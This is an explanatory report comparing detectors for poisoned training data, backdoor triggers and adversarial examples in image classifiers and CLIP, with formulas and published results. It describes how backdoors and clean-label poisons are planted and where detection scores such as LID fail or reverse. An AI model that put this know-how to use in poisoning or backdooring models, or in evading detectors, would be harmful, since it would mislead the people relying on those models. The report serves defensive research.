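# Whether Poison Detection and Adversarial-Example Detection Rely on the Same Signals

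## Two attacks, and why detecting them looks alike

An image classifier learns from labelled examples and then assigns labels to new images. An attacker can plant or alter items in the training data to change what the model learns (poisoned examples), or alter an input at test time so that the trained model gets it wrong (an adversarial example). Researchers have mostly studied the two attacks separately and built separate detectors for them. But both attacks tamper with data and lead to wrong outputs, so it makes sense to try a detector for one on the other. Whether that works depends on whether the two kinds of detector rely on the same signals.

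### What each attack does to an image

The best-known adversarial example started as a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and calculated whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the network's error. They then changed every pixel by the same tiny amount in that direction. The perturbation is η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), where x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters, J the training loss and ε the size of the step. They set ε to 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record. The resulting image, shown in the review *Adversarial Examples* (2017), is still plainly a panda, but the network classifies it as a gibbon.

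Such a small change is enough because its effects add up. An artificial neuron multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and sums the results. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average magnitude m, the sum increases by εmn. Larger images have more inputs, so a change too small to see in any one input can still change the sum a lot.

Poisoning attacks differ in what the attacker wants. One kind plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) copied training images of stop signs, pasted a small yellow square onto the copies, labelled them as speed-limit signs and trained a traffic-sign detector on the mixture. The detector averaged 89.3% accuracy on ordinary images, against 90.0% for one trained without the poisoned copies, but it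 labelled 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. The researchers then stuck a yellow Post-it on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. That photograph is a triggered input, a test-time input that carries the trigger. It looks much like the poisoned training examples, but it was never in the training set.

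Targeted poisoning aims at one particular test item and needs no trigger. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, wanted a chosen photo of a fish to come out as a dog. They altered a photo of a dog so as to minimise

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where t is the fish, b the original dog photo, and f(x) the activations that image x produces in the network's second-to-last layer. The space of such activations is called feature space, and each input is a point in it. The first term pulls the altered dog towards the fish in feature space; the second, weighted by β, keeps it looking like a dog. A person who labels the result will write "dog" and be right, which makes it a clean-label poison. When the victim retrains the network's last layer, the boundary between the classes shifts to keep the altered dog on the dog side,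 and the fish next to it goes along. One poison among 1,801 training images worked in all 1,099 trials, and accuracy on the test set fell by an average of only 0.2 points. Retraining every layer made the attack harder: it then took about 50 poisons and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

Availability poisoning is cruder and lowers overall accuracy. Against older, simpler classifiers, it can take very little poisoned data. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), a single added point raised the error on handwritten digits from 2–5% to 15–20%. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) lowered a deep network's accuracy by perturbing every training image in ImageNet. A picture of a hen, for instance, was changed so that a classifier would tend to read it as an ostrich, but it kept the label "hen". No pixel value changed by more than 4/255,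 yet a network trained on these images had an accuracy of 3.57% on clean images instead of 66.56%. The perturbations came from an ordinary adversarial attack on a network trained on clean data, so in this case the poisons are adversarial examples.

### Three detection jobs

"Poison detection" can mean two tasks. One is finding and removing poisoned examples from a training set. The other is detecting triggered inputs as they reach a trained model that may contain a backdoor. Detecting adversarial examples at run time is a third task.

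The literature makes these distinctions but does not always word them consistently. *TimeGuard* (2026), a paper on backdoors in forecasting models, separates defences that remove poisoned samples before training from defences that look for triggers at inference. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) makes a similar division, but describes STRIP, its example of a run-time method, as detecting "poisoned test inputs", meaning triggered ones. *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) lists STRIP among the tools for finding poisoned examples inside a training set. One method can evidently do both jobs, but success at one does not show that it can do the other.

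The two jobs differ in the data and time available to the defender. Someone filtering a training set has the whole set, usually with a label on every item, and no deadline. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues use this in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. They train a network on the suspect data, collect the activations for all items with the same label and check whether these fall into two clusters. This isn't possible at run time, when the defender has a single unlabeled input and typically a fraction of a second to check it.

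Some poisoning attacks also leave nothing to detect at run time. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency NIST (2025) notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones that require control of both training and test data. In the attack by Shafahi and colleagues, the fish photo is unaltered, so a run-time detector would find no tampering in it. The attacker altered a dog photo in the training set before the model was trained. Availability poisoning also leaves run-time inputs unaltered. Filtering is the only one of the three jobs that applies to these two attacks.

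This matters for interpreting the evidence on transfer, meaning whether a defence built for one of the two attacks also works against the other. Much of that evidence concerns triggered inputs at run time rather than the filtering of training data. *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tests adversarial-example detectors on triggered inputs and sets aside methods for finding poisoned training data, because a defender who does not have that data cannot use them. This choice is reasonable, but triggered inputs resemble adversarial examples more closely than poisoned training examples do. Triggered inputs and adversarial examples are both altered inputs for which a finished model gives a wrong answer, whereas a model has usually learned to give the labelled answer for a poisoned example it trained on.

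Detection also depends on which model the detector uses. In one experiment, Shafahi and colleagues altered a picture of a frog to match an airplane. In a clean network, the frog was almost at the same point in feature space as the airplane, where a detector might flag it as out of place. After they retrained all the layers with the poison included, changes in the early layers put the frog back among the other frogs in the deep layers.

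### The case for resemblance

Jin and colleagues argue that one detector could catch both attacks, since each makes a small change to an input and forces a wrong output. Most of the original image is still there after the change, so the activations in the network's first layers look like those of the original. By the last layers, they must look like those of some other class, because the output is wrong. Clean images seldom show this shift from one class to another between the first and last layers. A detector could therefore look for the shift without any information about which attack caused it or what the trigger looks like.

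Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDetect*, reach a similar view from work on object detection, the task of locating and naming the objects in a picture. They write that most detection methods target adversarial examples and some target poisoning, but that the distinction between the methods is "subtle" because both attacks usually perturb data. They make this remark in passing, as background to their experiments. Their setting also favours this view, because they studied visible patches in images of military vehicles and wanted a detector that needs no access to the model. A printed patch on a tank looks the same in an image whether it triggers a backdoor or exploits a weakness in an unpoisoned model, so a detector can distinguish the two attacks only if it uses the model. Most of the detectors relevant to this report do use it.

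The word "small" is also imprecise. In the panda picture, every pixel changes by less than one part in a hundred. The trigger that Jin and colleagues used on handwritten digits is a white square of 4 by 4 pixels on a 28-by-28 image, so 2% of the pixels change, and those may go from black to white. Both changes look minor to a person, but they may disturb a network in different ways. Transfer is worth trying as long as both disturb it somehow, but that doesn't establish which measurement will show the disturbance, or whether an attacked input will score high or low on it.

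### The case against

The same paper also sets out the main difference, and it is easiest to see in the two problems that the attackers solve. For an adversarial example, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ that will

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f_θ(x + δ) ≠ f_θ(x)

where f_θ is the model with parameters θ. For a backdoor, the attacker looks for a trigger δ and new parameters θ* that will

minimise ‖θ* − θ‖ + λ‖δ‖ subject to, for every x, f_θ*(x) = f_θ(x) and f_θ*(x + δ) ≠ f_θ(x)

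with λ setting how much the size of the trigger counts. In the first problem the attacker starts afresh for each input and leaves the model alone. In the second, one δ has to work on every input, and the attacker changes the model to make it work. Jin and colleagues draw a geometric conclusion. An adversarial example has no reason to go further than just across the boundary between two classes, whereas a trigger that must carry every input across will land most of them deep in the wrong class. A detector that looks for inputs close to a boundary would then find the adversarial examples and pass the triggered inputs as unusually safe.

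Chen and colleagues point out that a backdoor attacker can choose any convenient pattern, such as a sticker, and train the model to respond to it, while the maker of an adversarial example is limited to perturbations that work on the given input and model. They also observe that poisoned and clean items get the same label for different reasons. The model labels a real speed-limit sign correctly because it has the features of one, but it gives a poisoned stop sign the same label because it has the features of a stop sign plus a sticker. Jin and colleagues say something similar when arguing that the two attacks resemble each other. Both groups expect a visible anomaly inside the network, but they disagree about whether it will look different when it comes from a learned association, as in a backdoor attack, than when it comes from an exploited weakness, as in an adversarial example.

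Gu and colleagues had distinguished the two attacks more sharply in 2017. They described adversarial inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models", whereas an attacker puts a backdoor in deliberately. They expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone fixed the bugs, because neural networks are meant to recognise particular properties of an input and treat them specially. Their traffic-sign networks partly support this. In the last convolutional layer, they found groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present, which a clean network does not have. The backdoored network treats a yellow square as an ordinary feature, so a triggered input may produce the steady, confident response that detectors of adversarial examples tend to treat as a sign of a benign input.

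This is usually true, but both kinds of attack have exceptions. NIST describes universal perturbations, which are single patterns that make an unaltered model misclassify most images and also work on models with other architectures. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that even ordinary adversarial examples often fool several differently trained models. Pan and colleagues mention backdoor attacks that use a different trigger for every sample. So a detector that relies on one pattern recurring across many inputs might catch some adversarial attacks and miss some backdoors.

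### What it takes to use the same signal

Nearly every detector discussed here computes a score for each example and compares it with a threshold. Two detectors use the same signal in a strong sense if they measure the same quantity, treat the same direction (high or low) as the mark of an attack, and use the same threshold. They may well have only the quantity in common.

Jin and colleagues describe one detection method meant to work unchanged against both attacks and another that must be adjusted for each. The first measures how densely clean examples surround an input in feature space, using a reference set of examples that the defender trusts to be clean. Low density marks both adversarial examples and triggered inputs, and the same threshold applies to both. The second method adds random noise to the model's parameters and counts how often the predicted label changes. Adversarial examples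 change label more often than clean inputs under light noise, while triggered inputs change label less often than clean inputs under heavier noise. To detect triggered inputs instead of adversarial examples, the defender must reverse the direction of the test and reset both the threshold and the noise level. Without these changes, the detector would let triggered inputs through.

At a given threshold, a detector's true positive rate is the share of attacked examples it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of clean examples it wrongly flags. A looser threshold raises both. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC, which is the chance that a random attacked example scores as more suspicious than a random clean one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5 the ranking is reversed, so a detector with an AUROC of 0.1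 would reach 0.9 if its scores were flipped.

AUROC can test whether two settings share a quantity and a direction, but not whether they share a threshold, because it covers all thresholds. Suppose clean images score below 1, triggered inputs around 3 and adversarial examples around 5. The AUROC is close to 1 for both attacks, but a defender who has set the threshold at 4 to catch adversarial examples will miss almost every triggered input.

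AUROC is also a weak guide to how a detector performs at the low false positive rates people use in practice. For example, a detector that scores 90% of attacked examples above every clean example and the other 10% at random has an AUROC of 0.95. So does a detector that scores every attacked example above 95% of clean examples and below the remaining 5%. At a false positive rate of 1%, the first catches about 90% of attacks and the second catches none.

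### Why a 1% false positive rate may or may not do

Suppose a training set of one million images contains 100 poisoned ones, a poisoning rate (the poisoned share of the training set) of 0.01%. A detector that catches 95% of attacked examples at a false positive rate of 1% is good by most published standards. It would flag 95 of the poisoned images but also 9,999 of the 999,900 clean ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. A real detector would probably do worse, since Pan and colleagues found that existing filters already do poorly at a poisoning rate of 0.05%, five times higher.

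This result may be tolerable for someone filtering a training set. Discarding everything flagged removes about 1% of the data, once, before the model has any users, and staff can review the flagged images or find replacements. The loss matters more if the false alarms fall mostly on one rare class. The five poisons left behind may matter too. They are few for an attack that needs about fifty, but the attack with the altered dog photo needed only one.

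If the million images are instead requests from users, 100 of them attacks, and the detector refuses whatever it flags, it refuses 9,999 legitimate requests to stop 95 attacks, or about 105 for each attack stopped. The same happens with every further million requests. Finding replacement data afterwards can't fix these refusals, and in a car, refusing to read a road sign is itself a failure.

A much larger share of a detector's flags are correct when attacks are less rare among the inputs that reach it. NIST cites a commercial phishing-page detector that passed the cases it was unsure of to human analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The detector from the example above would flag 95 of those and 45 of the clean cases, so about two flags in three would be correct. Without such a first screening, the detector would need a false positive rate of about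 one in 10,500 to refuse only one honest user for each attack it stopped.

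## Measuring how far an example lies from clean ones

The density measure that Jin and colleagues could use unchanged against both attacks is one of a family of scores that measure how far an example's network activations lie from those of clean examples. Researchers brought three of these scores into attack detection to catch adversarial examples: kernel density in 2017, then Mahalanobis distance and local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) in 2018. Two others, the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour and the simplified local outlier factor (SLOF), come from data mining, where people use them to find faulty sensors, for example. The five scores can disagree sharply. In one test on poisoned images, LID ranked nearly every poison as less suspicious than the clean images, while the distance to the k-th neighbour ranked all the poisons as the most suspicious.

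### Distance from a whole class

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, start from the class that the network predicts for an input x. They sum over all training examples xᵢ of that class:

K(x) = Σ exp(−‖f(x) − f(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

Here f gives the activations in the last hidden layer, and σ, the bandwidth, sets how far each training example's influence reaches. A training example at distance σ adds 0.37 to the sum and one at distance 3σ adds about 0.0001, so K(x) is high only where many clean examples are close by, and a low value marks an attack. If σ is too small, the density has gaps even between clean examples, and if σ is too large, the density differs little from place to place. The best σ varies a lot between datasets. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, chose 3.79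 for handwritten digits but 0.26 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

Adversarial examples are expected to have low density because natural images fill only a thin part of the space of all possible images, and a perturbation that changes the predicted label without changing the content should push an image out of that part. Feinman and colleagues tracked density at each step of an iterative attack on handwritten digits. The density under the correct class fell and the density under the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the step where the prediction changed. So an adversarial example approaches the wrong class, and kernel density detects it only if it stops well short of the clean examples there. Feinman and colleagues also measured the network's uncertainty to detect adversarial examples that get closer.

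Mahalanobis distance also compares an input with whole classes, but takes their shape into account. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, calculate the mean activations μ_c of each class c and a single covariance matrix Σ, which describes how examples vary around their class means. The distance to the closest class is

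M(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ rescales each direction by how much clean examples vary along it. Suppose they vary with a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, with no correlation between the two. A shift of 5 in the first direction adds 0.25 to M, and a shift of 5 in the second adds 25, although the ordinary distance is the same. Lee and colleagues put a minus sign in front of the formula, so a low value marks an attack. They also calculate the score at several layers and learn a weight for each, because earlier layers often separate attacked from clean inputs better than the last layer.

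### Scores from the nearest neighbours

The distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, or k-dist, needs no classes and no assumption about their shape. If k is 16, the score is the radius of the smallest ball around the example that contains 16 others. A high value marks an outlier. But clean images of rare subjects also have few neighbours, so k-dist can flag them as well. SLOF corrects for this by comparing the example's k-dist with that of each of its k nearest neighbours o:

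SLOF(x) = (1/k) Σ k-dist(x) / k-dist(o)

A score near 1 means that the example's surroundings are about as dense as its neighbours', while a score well above 1 means that the example's are sparser.

LID measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows as a ball around the example expands. If points are spread evenly over a flat sheet, doubling the radius captures four times as many (2²), and in a solid block it captures eight times as many (2³). The exponent is the dimension. Ma and colleagues estimate it from the distances r₁ to r_k between x and its k nearest neighbours:

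LID(x) = −[(1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ / r_k)]⁻¹

If k = 4 and the neighbours lie at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the ratios to the largest distance are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and their logarithms are −1.39, −0.69, −0.29 and 0. The mean is −0.59, so LID is 1/0.59, or about 1.7. With distances of 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, the mean logarithm is only −0.08 and LID rises to about 12.5, because the growing ball contains no neighbours until its radius reaches 3.4 and contains all four by 4. Multiplying the first set of distances by ten, to 10, 20, 30 and 40, leaves the ratios unchanged, so LID is still 1.7 even though the point is ten times as far from each neighbour.

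This last change does raise the other two scores. The distance to the fourth neighbour rises from 4 to 40, and SLOF rises from 1 to 10 if each neighbour has its own fourth neighbour at distance 4. Absolute distance cancels out of the LID formula, so a poison far from all the clean data can get an ordinary LID score if the distances to its neighbours are in ordinary proportions. This may be why LID can miss isolated poisons, although that is an inference from the formula.

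### Adversarial examples under these scores

Ma and colleagues proposed LID because of the opposite failure, in which distance and density don't distinguish an adversarial example from a normal one. They constructed one of each with the same mean distance to their neighbours (0.19) and the same kernel density (0.92), but the adversarial example had an LID of 4.36 and the normal one 1.53. They argue that adversarial examples should have a high LID because a perturbation can change every pixel, and so can move an image in directions in which natural images hardly vary. The altered image then has neighbours from more than one class, which together span more dimensions than any single class.

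Their experiments supported this. On CIFAR-10, LID had an AUROC of 0.989 against the strongest of five attacks, compared with 0.914 for kernel density. Against the one-step gradient attack, the method behind the panda picture, the figures were 0.824 and 0.649. The LID scores of adversarial and clean examples differed clearly only in the later layers, and most at the output, so a defender who scored only an early convolutional layer would have detected almost nothing.

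The LID detector was a logistic regression trained on labelled clean and attacked examples, with the LID at each layer as its inputs, so it could learn whether high or low values marked an attack. A defender against poisoning may not have such labels, and someone who uses raw LID scores has to make that choice in advance.

The strongest attack in that study still stopped soon after crossing the class boundary. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* (2018) reports that LID works poorly on high-confidence adversarial examples, which lie further inside the wrong class. When the attacker crafted them on a different network, LID was ineffective even after training on the same attack at the same confidence. LID may have the same problem in backdoor detection, since triggered inputs also tend to land deep in the wrong class. Weerasinghe, Alpcan and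 colleagues (2021), in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*, note that researchers had often used LID without fully explaining why it can detect attacks, which makes it hard to predict where it will fail.

Recent work still uses these scores. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) uses LID and Mahalanobis distance as baselines for adversarial images. In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply k-neighbour distance, LID, kernel density and Mahalanobis distance to CLIP and similar models. CLIP learns from captioned images and places each image close to its caption in a shared feature space. Clean examples in this space vary mostly along a few directions, more so than in an ordinary image classifier. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues argue that a perturbation moves an image in the other directions, so it lies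 further from a random clean example than the original image did. They report consistently high AUROCs, using a batch of clean examples as the reference set.

### Poisoned images with captions

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, tried several of the same scores on CLIP's training data. They used the 2.3 million pairs still available for download from CC3M, a collection of captioned web images. In the basic attack, they pasted a 16-by-16-pixel black and white patch onto some of the images and changed the captions of those images to phrases such as "a photo of a banana". Poisoning 0.01% of the pairs, or about 230, was enough to make the trained model classify every test image with the patch as a banana.

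To find the poisons, they trained a model on the poisoned data and compared the activations for each image with those for a random batch of 2,048 pairs, using k = 16. Unlike the trusted reference set in *GeoDetect*, the batch came from the same suspect data, but it could serve as a reference set because almost all of it was clean.

The table gives AUROCs for six of the attacks with two CLIP image encoders, ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) and ViT-B-16 (a transformer). An image encoder turns an image into a point in feature space. The poisoning rate was 0.1% unless the table lists another rate.

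| Attack | ResNet-50: LID | k-dist | SLOF | ViT-B-16: LID | k-dist | SLOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (0.01% for ResNet-50) | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.454 | 0.985 | 0.964 |
| Periodic signal over the whole image | 0.540 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.176 | 0.993 | 0.973 |
| Faint second image blended in | 0.549 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.129 | 0.997 | 0.884 |
| Three triggers with different targets | 0.971 | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.779 | 0.783 | 0.862 |
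| Clean-label patch (0.07%) | 0.882 | 0.968 | 0.971 | 0.703 | 0.692 | 0.715 |
| One chosen image, no trigger (0.01%) | 0.806 | >0.999 | >0.999 | 0.790 | 0.957 | 0.985 |

With ResNet-50, k-dist and SLOF found nearly all the poisons. LID scored 0.99 on the patch but 0.54 on the periodic signal, which is barely better than guessing. Huang and colleagues conclude that LID is not robust to different triggers, but the patch attack also had only a tenth of the periodic signal's poisoning rate. When they raised the patch's rate to 0.1%, LID fell to 0.70, so about two thirds of the gap seems to come from the number of poisons rather than the trigger. With ViT-B-16 and the blended image, LID scored 0.13, which means it usually ranked poisons as less suspicious than clean examples.

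SLOF's performance also depended on the encoder, and by more than its AUROC shows. With ViT-B-16, a defender using SLOF would have to flag 63% of the clean pairs to catch 95% of the blended poisons, compared with 0.07% using k-dist. Since the defender controls the training, Huang and colleagues suggest filtering the data with ResNet-50 and training any other encoder on what remains. Scoring all of CC3M took about 15 minutes on four data-centre GPUs, not counting the roughly 100 GPU-hours spent training the first model.

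They also tested whether filtering stops the attacks. They scored every pair with DAO, a variant of SLOF that raises each ratio to the power of the neighbour's LID. They then removed the 10% of pairs with the highest scores and retrained ResNet-50 models from scratch. The success rate of the patch attack fell from 100% to 0%, and that of the periodic signal fell from 67.3% to 0.2%. Two attacks partly survived. A photo filter used as a trigger still worked 9.6% of the time, and the three triggers with different targets worked 15% of the time. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most one percentage point. Removing 1% of the data was enough to stop the patch attack.

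Clean-label poisons, where the attacker adds the patch only to images whose captions already mention bananas, were harder to find. Catching 95% of them meant flagging 11–13% of the clean pairs with ResNet-50 and about 80% with ViT-B-16, although the ViT-B-16 attack worked only 19% of the time. The results on CC12M and RedCaps are more worrying, because the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on both, while k-dist and SLOF had AUROCs of only 0.88 to 0.90. These poisons are probably harder to detect because a patched banana with a banana caption still has much in common with the clean bananas around it. Even so, removing 10% of CC3M reduced the success rate with ResNet-50 from 95% to 0. At least 80 of the roughly 1,600 poisons must have remained, so an attack that depends on many poisons can fail even if the filter misses some.

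Huang and colleagues also looked at the highest-scoring images in CC3M without adding any poisons. Some were placeholders reading "this image is no longer available", which still had their old captions. Discarding these does no harm, which helps explain why the filtered models lost so little accuracy. The highest-scoring images also included 798 similar pictures of birthday cakes, about 0.03% of the data, all with the same caption about candles in the form of a number. The researchers suspected an accidental backdoor and searched for a pattern that would make a model match any image to that caption. The pattern they found worked on 92% of ImageNet test images with their own model, and another worked on 99% with a public model trained on CC12M.

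Such a search could also produce a universal perturbation, which needs no backdoor. To check this, the researchers ran two searches for a pattern that would make the model classify any image as a great white shark, and the resulting patterns worked on only 45% and 13% of images. The comparison is slightly uneven because the cake search started from a picture of a cake and the shark searches from random pixels, but the gap is large. No attacker had planted the cakes, so these scores detect unusual data whatever its cause.

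### How the poisoning rate changes the scores

Huang and colleagues attribute k-dist's success to the rarity of poisons. Images with the same trigger lie close together in feature space and far from clean images. A poison that is alone in its batch therefore has only distant, clean neighbours, but if the batch contains many poisons, its nearest neighbours are other poisons. They tested this explanation with the patch attack, and the table gives the AUROCs and the average number of poisons in a batch of 2,048.

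| Poisoning rate | Poisons per batch | LID | k-dist | SLOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 0.698 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1% | 20 | 0.003 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 102 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| 10% | 205 | 0.012 | 0.954 | 0.630 |
| 10%, with k = 256 | 205 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

LID separates poisons from clean examples almost perfectly at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, but at 1% its ranking is almost completely reversed. A defender could flip the score to catch nearly every poison at 1%, but the flipped score would miss nearly all of them at 0.01%. Defenders usually don't know the poisoning rate, so they can't know which direction to use.

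The formula shows how this can happen. A lone poison whose four nearest neighbours are at distances of 37, 38, 39 and 40 has an LID of about 26, which is suspiciously high. If a second poison is added at a distance of 0.1, the four nearest distances become 0.1, 37, 38 and 39. LID drops to about 0.7, while the distance to the fourth neighbour only falls from 40 to 39.

The attack without a trigger can be used to check this explanation. All its poisons use the same image with different captions, so any two of them lie at almost the same point. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a given copy has an 81% chance (0.9999²⁰⁴⁷) of being the only one in its batch. If lone copies score above all clean images and the rest score below them, LID should have an AUROC of about 0.81. The reported values are 0.81 and 0.79 for the two encoders on CC3M, 0.81 on CC12M and 0.82 on RedCaps. Catching 95% of the copies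 should also require a false positive rate close to 100%, because nearly a fifth of them would rank below the clean images. On CC3M, the rate was above 99.9% with both encoders. Huang and colleagues do not make this calculation, which is an inference, but it closely matches their results.

Their own explanation of k-dist does not fully account for why it remained perfect at poisoning rates up to 5%. At a rate of 1%, an average batch already contains more than 16 poisons, so the 16th neighbour of a poison should often be another poison and k-dist should begin to fail. Presumably the poisons, though grouped together, were still further from one another than clean images are from their neighbours. If the poisons were grouped more tightly, k-dist might fail at a much lower poisoning rate.

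A larger k delays the failure, as the last row shows, but makes the comparison less local. A smaller batch also helps because it contains fewer poisons, but estimates from fewer points are noisier. Ma and colleagues detected adversarial examples with batches of only 100 and k = 20, and larger batches improved their results. Their reference batches contained only normal images, so an adversarial example never had another one as a neighbour, and they didn't face this trade-off. Someone who applies a distance score to poisoned training data has no such guarantee without a trusted reference set.

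### Poisons that lie too close

Some poisons can be detected because they are unusually close to their neighbours. Beta Poisoning, an availability attack, blends several real examples of one class into a new example and gives it the label of another class. The blends end up near the average of the first class and very close to one another. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, therefore flag examples with an unusually low average distance to their neighbours. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, this separated the poisons from the clean data without error. A detector that looks for high distances would have ranked the same poisons among the cleanest examples. But the researchers designed the test after studying what this attack produces, which a defender facing an unknown attack cannot do.

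The theory of outlier detection allows for both directions. Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues (2024) introduced DAO in *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection*. It compares the density around a point's neighbours with the density around the point itself. They note that a ratio below 1 is also anomalous, because it indicates an unusual concentration of data at that point, but they set out to find only values above 1. The direction can also depend on what the defender measures. *GradID* (2025) estimates intrinsic dimension from the gradients of a model's parameters and predicts that adversarial examples will have a lower dimension than natural ones, the opposite of what researchers usually expect in input space.

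Even with the direction settled, a fixed threshold may not work in other settings. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) uses the local outlier factor, the older score that SLOF simplifies, to score clients instead of images when many clients jointly train one model. Honest clients score about 1 and malicious ones higher, but the best threshold shifts with the share of attackers and with how much the clients' data differ. A single round of detection with a fixed threshold therefore misses some attackers or flags honest clients.

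A defender who already has a few confirmed poisons can avoid choosing a direction. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, compare each training image with a small set of examples that experts have verified as clean or poisoned. With s as the similarity between two images in feature space, the score is

p(x) = Σ over verified poisons exp(τ · s(x, g)) / Σ over all verified examples exp(τ · s(x, g))

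where g is a verified example and τ sets how strongly the closest ones dominate. In effect, this is the density of known poisons around x as a share of the density of all verified examples. It doesn't matter whether the poisons are isolated or crowded, as long as new ones resemble the old. On CIFAR-10 with 500 clean-label poisons for attacks without a trigger, SAGE found at least 480 in every setting and discarded less than 2% of the training data.

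Han and colleagues train the network that measures similarity on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, so the poisons do not affect the feature space. Their detector therefore has to recognise the perturbations themselves, whereas the CLIP model of Huang and colleagues had learned the trigger from the poisoned data, which helped to separate the poisons from clean examples. Verified clean examples are hard to obtain. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons of this kind. In the same study, one poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones made a detector based on image frequencies perform worse than chance. In Han and colleagues' own tests, covering the classes evenly mattered more than the number of verified clean examples.

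## Disturbing the input or the model and watching the prediction

Some detectors change the input or the model, run the prediction again and measure how much it moves. Researchers use this measurement against both poisoning and adversarial examples, but they usually expect opposite results. The predicted label tends to change more readily for adversarial examples than for clean inputs, and less readily for inputs that contain a poisoning trigger.

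### Fragile predictions as a sign of adversarial examples

Feature squeezing removes detail that a classifier shouldn't need. In *Feature Squeezing* (2017), Xu, Evans and Qi reduce the number of colours in an image or smooth it. To leave i bits per colour channel, they multiply each pixel value (between 0 and 1) by 2ⁱ − 1, round to a whole number and divide by 2ⁱ − 1 again. With one bit, every pixel of a handwritten digit becomes black or white. Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of the pixels in a small window. The score is the largest change that any of these squeezers g causes in the prediction:

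max over g of ‖h(x) − h(g(x))‖₁

Here h(x) is the list of class probabilities, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute changes. A high score indicates an attack. For example, if squeezing changes the probabilities of two classes from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.8, the score is 1.4.

Feature squeezing undoes many perturbations. On CIFAR-10, a network classified only 2% of attacked images correctly, but 77% after smoothing with a 2-by-2 window. Smoothing also lowered its accuracy on clean images from 95% to 89%. The squeezer has to suit the attack. On handwritten digits, reducing the image to one bit restored the correct label for every image from an attack that changes many pixels moderately, but for none from an attack that changes a few pixels drastically. Smoothing with a 3-by-3 window restored the correct label for about 60% of the images from the second attack. *Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering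 to Noise?* (2021) lists overall detection rates for feature squeezing of 98% on digits, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet. It also notes that the method was not tested on randomly noisy images, which might set off false alarms.

Random noise can replace the squeezers. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, calculate

Δ(x) = ‖h(x) − h(x + ε)‖₁

where ε is Gaussian noise, and treat a large Δ as a sign of attack. *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing* (2018) also relies on random changes to the input.

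The defender can disturb the network instead of the input. Dropout switches off a random selection of neurons, normally only during training. Feinman and colleagues keep it on at test time, run the same input many times and use the variance of the outputs as a score, with high variance marking an attack. This is the uncertainty measure they added to kernel density. Yu and colleagues set thresholds on the two scores and caught 59% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 10%, compared with 89% for feature squeezing.

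Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, make many slightly altered copies of a network, for example by adding noise to its weights or inverting the activation of some neurons. They discard copies with less than 90% of the original's accuracy. The score is the share of the remaining copies that give the input a different label:

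ς(x) = (number of copies fᵢ with fᵢ(x) ≠ f(x)) / (number of copies)

When 1% of the neurons were inverted in each of 500 copies of a digit classifier, clean images changed label in 1.3% of copies. Adversarial examples changed label in 48% of copies when made with the one-step gradient attack, and in 12% when made with a stronger attack by Carlini and Wagner that keeps the perturbation small. On CIFAR-10, clean images changed label in 2.2% of copies and adversarial examples in 10–31%, depending on the attack.

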